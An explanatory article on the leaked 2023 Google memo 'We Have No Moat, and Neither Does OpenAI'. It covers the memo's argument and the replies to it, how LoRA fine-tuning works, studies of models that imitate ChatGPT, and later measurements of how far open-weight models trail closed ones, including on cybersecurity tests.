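# The leaked Google memo "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI"

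## What the memo argued and how readers replied in 2023

"We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI" is an internal Google document from the spring of 2023. Its author, the software engineer Luke Sernau, predicted that language models anyone could download and modify would overtake the ones Google and OpenAI kept under their own control. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT the previous November, Google had introduced a rival called Bard in February, and people inside Google saw the contest as one between the two companies.

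The word "moat" comes from investors, who use it to mean a lasting advantage that protects a company's profits from competitors. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*, traced it to Buffett's comparison of a successful business to a castle, which needs a moat to keep competitors from making a credible challenge. Patents, a famous brand, or costs that fall with size can all serve as moats. Buffett cared most about how long the advantage lasts. Sernau never defined the word. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, complained of the omission in Interconnects' *Unfortunately, OpenAI and Google have moats*, and some of the disagreement that followed was between people who had different moats in mind.

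Sernau posted the document on an internal Google system in early April. Over the next few weeks his colleagues shared it thousands of times, a person told Bloomberg (Love, Metz and Alba, *'We have no secret sauce'*, 2023). Someone then put it on a public Discord server and gave the newsletter SemiAnalysis permission to republish it. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text there on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, without naming the writer. They wrote that they had verified the document was genuine, but that it was one employee's opinion and that neither they nor the other researchers they had asked agreed with it. Love and colleagues identified Sernau on 5 May. His LinkedIn page said he had been a senior software engineer at Google since March 2019, working from Seattle (Baker City Herald, *Google Employee Makes Scathing Criticism*, 2023). He did not answer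 reporters, and Google would not comment on the content.

The published text must differ from the version Google's staff first read. It ends with a timeline whose last entry is dated 15 April, so Sernau probably kept editing the memo after first posting it.

### Open models and the LLaMA leak

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. A model is open if anyone can download its weights, whatever the licence. (Sernau wrote "open source", which suggests a freer licence than many of these models had.) A closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, stays on its maker's computers, and customers can use it only through a product or a programming interface.

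Developers build a chatbot in stages. They first train a model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, which takes a long time and is very expensive. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but answers questions badly, because it only continues the text it is given. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, typically instructions paired with good answers. Many then add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people pick the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the chatbot is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

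Good base models were scarce in early 2023. On 24 February Meta, the parent company of Facebook, announced LLaMA, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied. On 3 March someone leaked them. The licence still forbade commercial use, but anybody could now experiment, and people did, at a pace that clearly startled Sernau. By 12 March a developer had LLaMA running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a pocket-sized hobbyist computer. The next day a group at Stanford released Alpaca, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, and code by the programmer Eric Wang let people do that fine-tuning within hours on a single gaming graphics card. A group of universities followed on 19 March with Vicuna, which cost $300 to train. Nearly all of Sernau's evidence came from the six weeks after the leak.

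### A chain of claims

In Sernau's argument, as Patel and Ahmad printed it, each claim depends on the one before. He starts from the fact that a capable base model was already circulating and nobody could withdraw it. He did not think the dubious legal status of the weights mattered much, because suing individuals over personal use was impractical and properly open replacements were on their way. The chip company Cerebras had already released a family of models that it trained from scratch.

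Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, let anyone with the base model improve it for about $100. Sernau wrote that the barrier to serious experiments had dropped from the output of a major research organisation to "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop". He claimed that outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

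Sernau then claimed that the improvements accumulate. One contributor teaches the model to follow instructions, another builds on that version to add dialogue, and a third adds the use of tools. A company that trains a new giant model from scratch discards all the refinements made to the old one. So after enough rounds, he argued, a small model that many people improve overtakes a large model that few people work on. His argument depends heavily on this step, which had the least evidence behind it. He could point to tests in which open chatbots scored close to ChatGPT, and to a month and a half of rapid releases, but no small model had yet overtaken a large one by accumulating improvements.

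Sernau cited image generation as a precedent. Marketplaces, user interfaces and product integrations had grown up around Stable Diffusion, an open image model, but not around OpenAI's closed Dall-E, and he thought Dall-E had become steadily less relevant as a result. He admitted that it "remains to be seen" whether language models would go the same way. His argument also needed evidence that modifying a model can matter more than its size. By his own description, Stable Diffusion won on "cultural impact", which shows only that tinkerers flock to a model they can modify.

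The memo also made two claims about Google's business. The first was that Google could not keep its methods secret, because its researchers kept leaving for competitors with what they knew, and because research on language models had become cheap enough for institutions all over the world to try many directions at once. The second was that customers would not pay for a product with usage restrictions when "free, unrestricted alternatives are comparable in quality". The second claim depended on the open models actually being comparable.

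He advised Google to stop competing with open-source developers and make it easier for them to connect their work to its own. He wanted it to publish the weights of small versions of its models, even though this meant giving up some control over them, and to take models under 20 billion parameters more seriously. When a new design made starting again unavoidable, Google should preserve the old model's capabilities through distillation, which trains the new model on the old one's outputs. He saw no point in withholding weights to prevent misuse, since anyone with bad intentions could download somebody else's model.

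Sernau wanted Google to follow its own example with the Chrome browser and the Android operating system, where it had given away the code and gained by owning the platform on which everyone else built. He thought Meta had reached that position in language models by accident, which made it the "one clear winner". Most of the open work used LLaMA's architecture, so Meta could build the results into its products and had in effect acquired a planet's worth of free labour. He wrote that OpenAI "doesn't matter" because open alternatives would eventually eclipse it unless it changed its stance on open source.

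Sernau did not address a tension in his argument. If owning the ecosystem is as valuable as he said, and if it lasts, then it is a moat. Taken literally, his argument is that no company could protect its profits by having the better model. This leaves open whether a company could protect them in some other way, and most of the replies addressed that question.

### Readers who found it persuasive

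The British programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote up the memo within hours. In Willison (2023), *Leaked Google document*, he called it the most interesting piece of writing about language models he had seen in a while, and said the analysis would hold even if the document were fake. He was persuaded by the claim that improvements to open models accumulate, which he explained the same day in a live discussion that became the Latent Space podcast episode *No Moat*. A LoRA add-on works only with the exact base model it was made for, he said, so a company that retrains its model every three months keeps making its add-ons obsolete. A five-year-old open model with layers of add-ons from all over the world might therefore outperform the company's newest.

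Willison was more cautious than Sernau about the present, though. He thought people had hyped the open models, and that none yet quite matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, even if some were "within spitting distance". He was enthusiastic partly because he didn't need a model that good for everything. He thought one that ran on his laptop was probably already good enough for a personal assistant that searches the web and summarises his notes.

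The trade press was also sympathetic. A writer at The Next Platform, a site about large computer systems, had assumed that language models would keep getting bigger, and concluded from the memo that outsiders were much further along than he had thought. He wrote that a small model with better data might beat a bigger one "for certain tasks", which is again a more modest claim than Sernau's. A week later, the memo reached a general readership through an editorial in The Economist, *A stochastic parrot in every pot* (2023).

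The most useful of the friendly replies came from the Stanford computer scientist Christopher Ré's group, because it separated the big companies' technical advantages from their advantages in business and resources. In its post of 5 May, Hazy Research (2023) agreed with Sernau that the technical advantages were eroding, and suspected that people had overstated them to begin with, but argued that the other advantages would last. Ré's group had reason to believe in open development. It had contributed to several of that spring's open projects, and it had watched TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, lose ground to PyTorch, which had a wider and more open community. But the post also mentioned that its author used ChatGPT regularly and still did not know many people who had switched from Google to Microsoft's Bing for search.

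### Readers who did not

Lambert made the most detailed case against the memo, although he wanted open models to win. He agreed with Sernau about LoRA and the value of small, carefully chosen datasets, and he agreed that the model itself is no moat. But he argued in Interconnects that user data and users' habits protected Google and OpenAI.

Lambert's argument about data concerns the later stages of training. His rules of thumb were that teaching a base model to follow instructions takes at least 10,000 written answers, and that RLHF takes at least 100,000 human comparisons. These numbers are tiny beside the trillions of words in a base model's training text, but the examples have to resemble what real users ask, and developers can rarely scrape such examples from the web. When Lambert and his colleagues looked through conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, they found only about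 half of the prompts usable, on a generous reading. Open collections barely reached 100,000 prompts after filtering. He guessed that Google and OpenAI might each receive that many in a day, and they could also see which users wrote the good ones.

Willison had already said on Latent Space that he doubted data was such an obstacle. Tens of thousands of examples seemed to be enough, and the software company Databricks had collected a usable set by asking its employees to write them. But he and Lambert were partly discussing different kinds of data. Willison's examples were of instruction-following, for which Lambert's figure is low. Lambert's larger figure was for the comparisons, where the only serious open effort was a volunteer project called Open Assistant. Lambert rated its data the best he and his colleagues had found for instruction-following, but still doubted that open data would reach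 even 75% of the quality of the closed companies' data.

He was blunter about habit. His rule of thumb was that a product has to be about ten times better before ordinary users will switch, and "ChatGPT" was becoming the word people used for talking to an AI. He also answered the claim that secrets leak. The general design of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had been mostly known since the week of its announcement, he wrote, but nobody outside OpenAI had anything close to it. If that is right, knowing a model's design does not help a competitor much without the money to train at the same scale. His argument about paying customers was weaker. He pointed out that ChatGPT and Bard were free, so an open model could not undercut them on price. That is true of the free products, but it doesn't explain where the money would come from.

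In his sharpest point, Lambert responded to Sernau's heading "We need them more than they need us" by noting that the open models that so impressed Sernau had learned mostly from the outputs of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Vicuna's developers, for instance, had fine-tuned it on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Sernau had mentioned this in his timeline as a clever way around OpenAI's restrictions, but did not ask what it implied. A model trained on another model's outputs may well come close to matching it, but it is hard to see how such training could make it better than the original. In the same month, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande 2023) reported experiments on this kind of copying and concluded that open developers would do better to build stronger base models.

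Emad Mostaque made a more general objection, even though he ran Stability AI, the company behind the openly released Stable Diffusion. He had said that closed models would always outperform open ones, because the maker of a closed model can build on whatever the open community produces and give nothing back. The hosts of Latent Space described this as the exact opposite of the memo's position. Licences weaken Mostaque's argument slightly, since Google could not lawfully have put LLaMA into a product. But methods are not restricted in this way, and Sernau himself had said that Meta was free to absorb everything people built on its model. Mostaque's argument does not establish how large the lead would be, and a closed model that is always slightly better than the best open one may still be hard to charge for.

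Others on the podcast doubted that the debate should be about model quality. One host could not understand why a company that already held people's email, calendars and documents was panicking. Another, Alessio Fanelli, pointed out that serving a free model to millions of people still takes expensive hardware, as many companies had learned with free software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made a different point, that almost nobody in Silicon Valley, including Facebook, has a moat.

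Google's leadership answered late and briefly. In a July interview, The Verge's *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* (2023), Demis Hassabis, the head of the company's merged AI division, Google DeepMind, said he thought the memo was real. He said that Google engineers often write such documents and that sometimes one gets out. He had not read this one in detail but disagreed with its conclusions, partly because of safety. People without the skill to build a powerful system could still alter a freely available one for malicious use. He also cited Google's research breakthroughs over the previous decade and said he "would bet on us". Neither reason directly addresses the memo's argument. Sernau had argued that Google could not keep its inventions to itself, which is compatible with a strong research record. The danger of releasing weights is a reason for a company to withhold its own, but doing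 so does nothing about weights that are already public.

SemiAnalysis gave its own view on 28 August. In *Google Gemini Eats The World*, Patel and Nishball (2023) divided the field into the "GPU-rich" and the "GPU-poor", after the processors that train and run AI models. A handful of companies had more than 20,000 of Nvidia's best chips each, and Patel and Nishball argued that everyone else was largely wasting time. Open developers were fine-tuning small models on hardware with too little memory, then measuring the results on public leaderboards that rewarded style over accuracy. Google was on course to put five times GPT-4's training computation into its own models by the end of the year. Patel and Nishball saw "no way" for the open side to compete unless it turned to better evaluations, more efficient designs and clean training sets of more than ten trillion tokens (a token is a word or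 a piece of one).

This comes close to contradicting Sernau's claim that speed of iteration beats size. But it weakens the case for hobbyists and start-ups much more than the case for open models, because someone with a huge budget could still choose to give away a good base model. Patel and Nishball counted Meta among the GPU-rich and expected it to have the world's second-largest stock of Nvidia's newest chips. They also noted that most open projects would be even worse off without Meta's generosity.

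### Where the two sides parted

By the end of the summer, the dispute had narrowed to three points, and a reader could agree with Sernau on one and disagree with him on the other two.

The narrowest disagreement is whether cheap fine-tuning can make up for a smaller base model. Sernau's argument that laptops could beat data centres depended on this being true. Lambert, Patel and Nishball all thought the models running on laptops either got their ability from elsewhere or only appeared to have it.

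Open models might catch up with closed ones even if fine-tuning contributed little, for example if a rich company kept publishing the weights of large new base models. They might also stay a fixed distance behind for years, repeatedly reaching the level that closed models had just passed, and then both sides could claim to have been right.

Finally, Sernau assumed that the quality of the free alternatives would determine whether customers kept paying for closed models. Lambert and Ré's group thought habit, users' data and the product around the model mattered at least as much, so a company might keep its customers after losing its technical lead.

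## Whether cheap fine-tuning could make up for a smaller model

Sernau's case for small models relied on one technique, LoRA, and on the claim that improvements made with it accumulate. The mathematics of both is simple enough to check.

### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights, called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft guessed in *LoRA* (2021) that the adjustment a new task needs is much simpler than the matrix being adjusted. So they kept the original matrix *W* fixed and trained two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product has the same shape as *W*. The adapted model uses *W* + *BA* wherever the original used *W*.

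A matrix with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, a size that occurs throughout the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, has 26.2 million entries. If *B* is 5,120 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 5,120, together they have 81,920 entries, or 1/320 as many. The 8 is the rank of the update, roughly the number of independent directions in which it can change what the matrix does. A matrix of this size could have a rank of up to 5,120. *B* starts as all zeros, so *BA* is also zero at first and the model behaves exactly as before. After training, the developer can permanently add *BA* to *W*, so the model runs no slower than the original.

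Sernau put the reduction at "up to several thousand" times, far more than 320. The rest comes from leaving most of the matrices unchanged. LLaMA-13B has 40 layers with several matrices in each, and adapting two per layer at rank 8 means training about 6.6 million numbers out of 13 billion, or about 2,000 times fewer. On GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, Hu and colleagues trained 37.7 million out of 175 billion, about 4,650 times fewer. LoRA still did at least as well as full fine-tuning on all three of their tests, which were writing database queries, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and summarising conversations. But they did not expect a low rank to be enough for every task, and wrote that retraining the whole model could certainly do better if the new task were in a language the model had not learned.

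LoRA reduces computation much less than it reduces the number of trained weights, because every example still has to pass through the whole model. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* puts LoRA's arithmetic at slightly more than two-thirds of that of full fine-tuning. Memory use falls much further, because full fine-tuning stores extra running values for every weight it changes. Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

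### Whether the updates stack

Sernau called LoRA updates "stackable". He wrote that each one is low-rank but their sum need not be, so a long series of cheap updates could eventually change a model as thoroughly as full retraining. The algebra is right, since ranks can add up. In the example above, 640 updates of rank 8 could reach the full rank of 5,120.

But rank only measures how much freedom an update has to change the matrix. Six hundred and forty updates filled with random numbers would almost certainly reach full rank too, and they would ruin the model. For Sernau's conclusion to follow, the updates must also work together and supply what a larger model has learned from its much longer training.

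One way contributors could combine updates is to train them separately on the same base model and add the results together, but then nobody has trained the combined model. Hu and colleagues meant their add-ons to be swapped, by subtracting *BA* to recover the original model and then adding a different pair for the next task. Other researchers have since worked on using several at once. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) has a whole category for methods that mix add-ons so that a model can handle a wider range of tasks. The amount of work on these methods suggests that plain addition often isn't good enough. Covering more tasks is also a more modest aim than overtaking a bigger model.

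The other way is to work in sequence, with each contributor starting from the last one's finished model. This is closer to what Sernau described, but training on a new task tends to damage a model's earlier abilities, a problem known as forgetting. LoRA usually does less damage than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared the two methods after training on 20 billion tokens of code. On tests of earlier abilities, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.545 and the LoRA model 0.617. On mathematics, though, LoRA at a high rank forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning did.

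LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning is also unreliable. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) confirmed that LoRA generally forgets less even when both methods learn the new task equally well, but found that it forgets more when the training steps are too large. *Least but not Last* (2026) found mixed results. In one set of tests, both methods were about 93% accurate, but LoRA had the worse forgetting score, 6.6 against 5.3. In another, LoRA was more accurate and forgot much less. Improvements therefore don't simply accumulate, although researchers can reduce the forgetting. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), a penalty on changes that would harm earlier knowledge recovered roughly four percentage points.

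Sernau was right that people would make and share add-ons in large numbers. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing supply of good ones on public sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face, which developers can use for particular tasks. This is closer to a library of separate add-ons than to a single model that everyone keeps improving.

### The scores behind the memo

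Sernau's evidence that small models had almost caught up came mainly from three comparisons with ChatGPT. Each measured how much a judge liked the answers.

The memo reproduced a chart from *Vicuna* (2023), the model's announcement by the university group LMSYS. The chart gave LLaMA-13B 68%, Alpaca 76%, Vicuna 92%, Bard 93% and ChatGPT 100%. LMSYS put 80 questions to the five chatbots and had GPT-4 mark Vicuna's answers alongside each competitor's, out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 points to ChatGPT's 693, which is 92%. The other percentages are based on each model's scores against Vicuna. LMSYS called the test "fun and non-scientific" and noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and code.

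LLaMA's 68% should have worried Sernau. LLaMA was the raw base model, with no training in how to answer questions, yet it still scored two-thirds as high as ChatGPT. The scoring was so generous that 92% cannot mean 92% of ChatGPT's ability.

Sernau also misdated Vicuna, listing it under 19 March. LMSYS announced it on 30 March, and the memo's own link to the announcement contains that date. Vicuna still followed Alpaca very quickly, but after 17 days rather than the six in the memo's timeline.

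The second comparison used a model from *Koala*, in which Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) at Berkeley fine-tuned LLaMA-13B for less than $100. About 100 crowd workers compared its answers to two sets of 180 prompts with those of other chatbots, without knowing which was which. More than half the time, they preferred Koala to ChatGPT or rated the two equal. Sernau's heading, "Real Humans Can't Tell the Difference", overstates this result, since the workers were judging quality rather than trying to tell the chatbots apart, and he himself noted that ChatGPT kept a slight edge. The researchers had also removed coding prompts from their own test set because crowd workers could not reliably check the answers. They warned that small models might pick up the confident style of large ones before their accuracy.

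Sernau's last entry was the volunteer project Open Assistant, whose model lost to ChatGPT by only 48.3% to 51.7% in a preference study. He headed it "Open Source RLHF at ChatGPT Levels", but the models released at launch had not been through RLHF, as The Decoder reported. heise online's *OpenAssistant* put the 48.3% figure at about 40% without some unusually favourable examples, and suggested that people may have liked the model partly because it refused fewer requests.

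A later version of the project's own paper, *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), reports that one of the project's models, built on the 40-billion-parameter Falcon, beat ChatGPT in chat ratings by 1,192 to 1,110. On HumanEval, a test of whether a model can write working programs, the same model scored 0.09 and ChatGPT scored 0.72. None of the project's models scored above 0.20. Someone who only chatted with them could easily have thought they had almost caught up with ChatGPT.

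Neither LMSYS nor the Koala team mentioned LoRA when describing how they trained their models. Each trained its model in a day or less on a server with eight data-centre processors. Much of the low cost that impressed Sernau therefore came from small datasets and a free base model rather than from LoRA.

### The test of imitation

In April, the Koala team suggested that careful work on data might do more for the field than making models bigger. In May, the same people and one new colleague tested that idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, which cites the memo as a sign of the growing belief that closed models would soon have no advantage.

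Gudibande and his co-authors fine-tuned three base models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two versions of LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion), on ChatGPT's outputs. They varied the amount of data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, most of it conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's. The imitations initially looked excellent, as the workers rated about 70% of their answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

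Tests with right answers gave a different picture. The team used one exam covering many school and university subjects, one set of factual questions and one set of programming problems. Training on broad ChatGPT conversations improved none of these scores, and more of it did not help. On the factual test, Natural Questions, it did harm:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After broad ChatGPT conversations | After ChatGPT answers to similar questions |
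|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

The crowd workers had been responding to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA did the same 13% of the time and the most heavily tuned version 81%, almost as often as a second answer from ChatGPT. Fine-tuning had made the models sound authoritative without adding to their factual knowledge. The researchers found this unsurprising because the imitation data was perhaps a thousandth the size of a base model's original training data, and fine-tuning on so little mostly draws out knowledge the model already has. Larger base models steadily improved the scores, so the researchers advised building better base models.

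The last column of the table gives Sernau more support. When the team trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions of the same kind as the test, it scored higher than the untuned model nearly twice its size. The larger model, with the same training, came close to ChatGPT. So cheap fine-tuning can make up for size on a narrow task, but Sernau was wrong to expect this for tasks in general.

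The study was limited to models of up to 13 billion parameters and to the simplest form of imitation, without any reinforcement learning. It also only partly supports Sernau's critics. If two developers have equally good base models, the researchers wrote, one can easily copy the other's style without expensive human-written examples. That counts against Lambert's idea that user data would protect Google and OpenAI, at least for a chatbot's style, and leaves the cost of the base model as their protection.

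The best result supporting Sernau's view came out the same month. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers and Pagnoni (2023) compressed the frozen base model to four bits per weight and trained an ordinary LoRA add-on, which let them fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48-gigabyte processor. Their best family of chatbots, Guanaco, reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score after 24 hours of training. They also found that training on a small, high-quality dataset could beat earlier results even with a smaller model.

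However, that score came from the Vicuna benchmark, which has the same weakness as before because it measures how good the answers look. The saving in memory was the more durable achievement, but it doesn't quite support Sernau's argument, because it meant that people with one good processor no longer had to settle for a small model.

### What later experiments found

In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up, measured how much a developer gives up by using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning on open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The team tried LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best training settings in each case, so that poor tuning would not make either method look worse than it was.

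On small and medium-sized datasets of instructions and worked reasoning, LoRA learned just as well as full fine-tuning. It fell behind when the data contained more information than the add-on could store. This agrees with the earlier finding by Biderman and colleagues that LoRA does worse in training that resembles a model's initial, very large training run. In some settings, LoRA also did worse when the model processed many examples at once, and a higher rank did not fix that.

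Thinking Machines Lab also found that it matters which matrices get an add-on. Hu and colleagues had adapted only those involved in attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words in a text to one another. That produced some of the largest savings, but it performs noticeably worse than adapting the other large matrices, even with the same number of trained parameters. Adapting every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama at rank 256 takes 0.7 billion trained parameters, about an elevenfold saving, so a developer with a lot to teach a model can't also get the several-thousand-fold saving.

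Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, is the exception. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on mathematical problems even at rank 1. The team's explanation is that this kind of training gives the model little information to absorb. Each attempt yields roughly one bit, which is whether the answer was right, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each yield at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 add-on for that Llama model has 3 million parameters. By the same reasoning, the team predicted that LoRA could reproduce the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which took 5.3 million attempts.

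This result supports cheap fine-tuning much more strongly than anything Sernau could cite, because it concerns the ability to solve problems and not just the style of the answers. But these experiments all compare two ways of training the same base model, and none shows a small base model outperforming a large one. Reinforcement learning depends especially directly on the base model, because a model that never reaches a correct answer gets no reward and learns nothing.

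## How far open models have stayed behind closed ones

If fine-tuning mostly draws out what a base model has already learned, open models could keep up only as long as someone kept publishing better base models. Companies did, usually some months after the release of a closed model with similar ability.

That delay, or lag, is the time since closed models first reached the level that the best open model has now. Raschka (2026) calculated it in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis built for comparing models over several years. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 64 days earlier. By 3 December nobody had released a better open model, and the lag had grown to 93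 days. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, was at 368.

The lag grows by a day every day, then drops when a better open model comes out. Raschka's figures for other well-known releases are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026. These are lags on the day of release, when they are shortest, so an average over the days between releases would be longer.

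### Three months, four months or six

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months.

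The estimated gap depends on how a match is defined, because every score is uncertain. Epoch recalculated its index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous, since a model can pass it while probably being worse. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the estimated gap grew from four months to six. Some comparisons are very close. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), and each score was uncertain by several points.

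Epoch's average gap rose from three months in 2025 to four in 2026, which is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. The 2025 confidence interval includes four months, and Epoch switched from averaging over score levels to averaging over days. The rise is also no evidence that open models are catching up, though Shayne Longpre, a PhD candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that "the moat is shrinking" and cited Epoch's research for a gap of three to six months.

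The lag also varies widely around the averages. By Epoch's ratings, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a few weeks in 2024, so the lag was zero. Raschka's lag of 71 days for the same model goes back to 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. Epoch scored Llama at 128 and Claude at 130, too close to separate, whereas Raschka made no allowance for near-ties.

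### Why SemiAnalysis found open models speeding up

SemiAnalysis, the newsletter that published the memo, reached a more dramatic result in August 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argued in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that each benchmark belongs to its own period, so a single trend line from 2023 to 2026 is misleading. They divided the history into three eras and chose about four typical tests for each. In each era, they set the best result to 100 and measured how long open models took to match the first important closed model.

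The first era was about making models bigger. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, while the first serious open challenger, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 39.9. Open models didn't close that 35.8-point gap until Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024. The second era began that September with OpenAI's o1-preview, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 started only 12.1 points behind, and an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. The third era is about agents, which use tools and work through long tasks on their own. Kimi K2.6 overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues concluded that the time open models take to catch up halves with each era.

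Three eras are very few data points for a trend, and the third has two possible lags, depending on which closed model's release the count starts from. The choice of tests matters just as much. Raschka's 130-day lag for DeepSeek-R1 counts from OpenAI's release of o1-preview, so on his index the original R1 had already matched that model. On SemiAnalysis's tests, matching o1-preview took about twice as long.

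More importantly, Cloutier and colleagues timed how long a particular closed model stayed ahead, while Epoch measured the distance to a frontier that keeps moving. Both results can be right, because closed companies have also sped up. SemiAnalysis counted a new frontier model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 in the second and every 51 in the third. An open model that took 8.5 months to catch up in the second era was therefore about two releases late, and one that took 4.8 months in the third was nearly three releases late.

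None of these figures is a forecast. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes between a backward-looking gap and a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is how long ago closed models were where open models are now, and the forward-looking gap is how long open models will need to reach today's frontier. Estimating the forward-looking gap requires assumptions about future spending on chips and researchers, and about how much AI will speed up AI development.

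### Tests the developers had not seen

All of these measurements rely heavily on public benchmarks, and developers can train models on tasks that closely resemble them. Epoch warned in May 2026 that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because open-model developers tune harder for the public ones. Across 17 benchmarks, open models lagged in 2026 by roughly four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Both lags were shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and had grown since.

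Amazon published a striking example on 1 December 2026, when it released its own open model, Ergo. In Amazon (2026), the company compared models on DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, and on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of training:

| Model | Weights | DeepSWE (public) | Amazon's held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Amazon Ergo | open | 74.2 | 65.4 |
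| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 71.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 71.2 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (previous generation) | closed | 69.2 | 55.3 |

Both open models beat the best closed ones on the public test, but on the held-out tasks they were closer to the previous generation. Ergo's lead over Kimi on those tasks is somewhat suspect because Amazon chose them, but that would not explain why two competitors' closed models did so much better than Ergo.

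Open models also appear to trail closed ones in everyday use. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own composite, yet the newsletter's staff still preferred Fable for their work. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the open models struggled even on the well-defined tasks.

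The true lag is probably also longer because outsiders can only test what companies release. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI had GPT-4 fully trained 218 days before the public could use it. They argued that such delays are nothing new and so cannot explain why catching up got faster. But a lag measured from the release date leaves out the months when the company already had the model.

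Some errors can make open models look further behind than they are. People who want to keep their questions secret usually run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to much of FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks. These problems could explain part of the difference between public and private tests, but probably not a gap as wide as the one in Amazon's results.

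### The lag in cybersecurity

Governments watch the lag most closely in hacking, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its weights are public. The UK's AI Security Institute runs its own tests, and in July 2026 its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step job that it estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI trusted the network comparison less because it had few such networks and could not tell whether the model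 lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would soon repeat the jump that the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By October, open models had nearly done so. Mantell and Stewart reported that the newer GLM-5.3 scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. That is a lag of six to seven months, although some of the scores came from only a few tests. The leading closed models had by then reached 171.

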